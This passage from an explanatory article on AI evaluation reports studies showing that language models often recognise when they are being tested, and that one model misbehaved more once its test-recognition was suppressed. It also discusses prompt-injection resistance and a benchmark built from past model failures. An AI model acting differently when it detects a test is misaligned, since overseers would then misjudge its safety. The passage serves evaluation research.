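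Other evidence suggests that models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model misbehaved more often in some tests after Anthropic suppressed internal activity linked to recognising tests.

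Detecting something suspicious can be correct behaviour. To resist prompt injection, a model has to detect when an email contains instructions that the user didn't write, and real attacks contain such instructions too. Relying on a sign that appears only in tests, such as an obviously invented company, is a fault. Developers can check for it by making test scenarios more realistic, or by replaying real conversations with one detail changed, and seeing whether the failure rate rises.

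The Gemini results don't require this explanation. A model that had only learned to resist familiar attacks would also do better on old texts than on new ones, without detecting that it was being tested. Both problems make a model look safer than it is, but they need different remedies. More varied attacks help if the model has only learned to resist familiar ones, but a model that detects tests can keep doing so through any number of attacks if they all share a feature that identifies them as tests.

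### Turning failures into an exam

Developers can also keep failures out of training and use them to measure models. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model had answered wrongly, then tested 18 models on them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

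A drop this large can occur even if the variants are no harder. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with random errors, would answer the same question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time. If it always failed on the same 3% of questions, its score would stay at 97% however often the team repeated them. The drop therefore shows that many of the failures are intermittent. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show how badly it can do on the same kind of task. The lower figure is more useful to someone who relies on a model every day.

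Since the questions come from past failures, the scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests. They also mean less for any later model that has trained on the questions. But developers can use the exam to find weaknesses. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. A laboratory could improve how its models process images in general, and keep the 544 questions out of the training data so that they can test whether the change worked.
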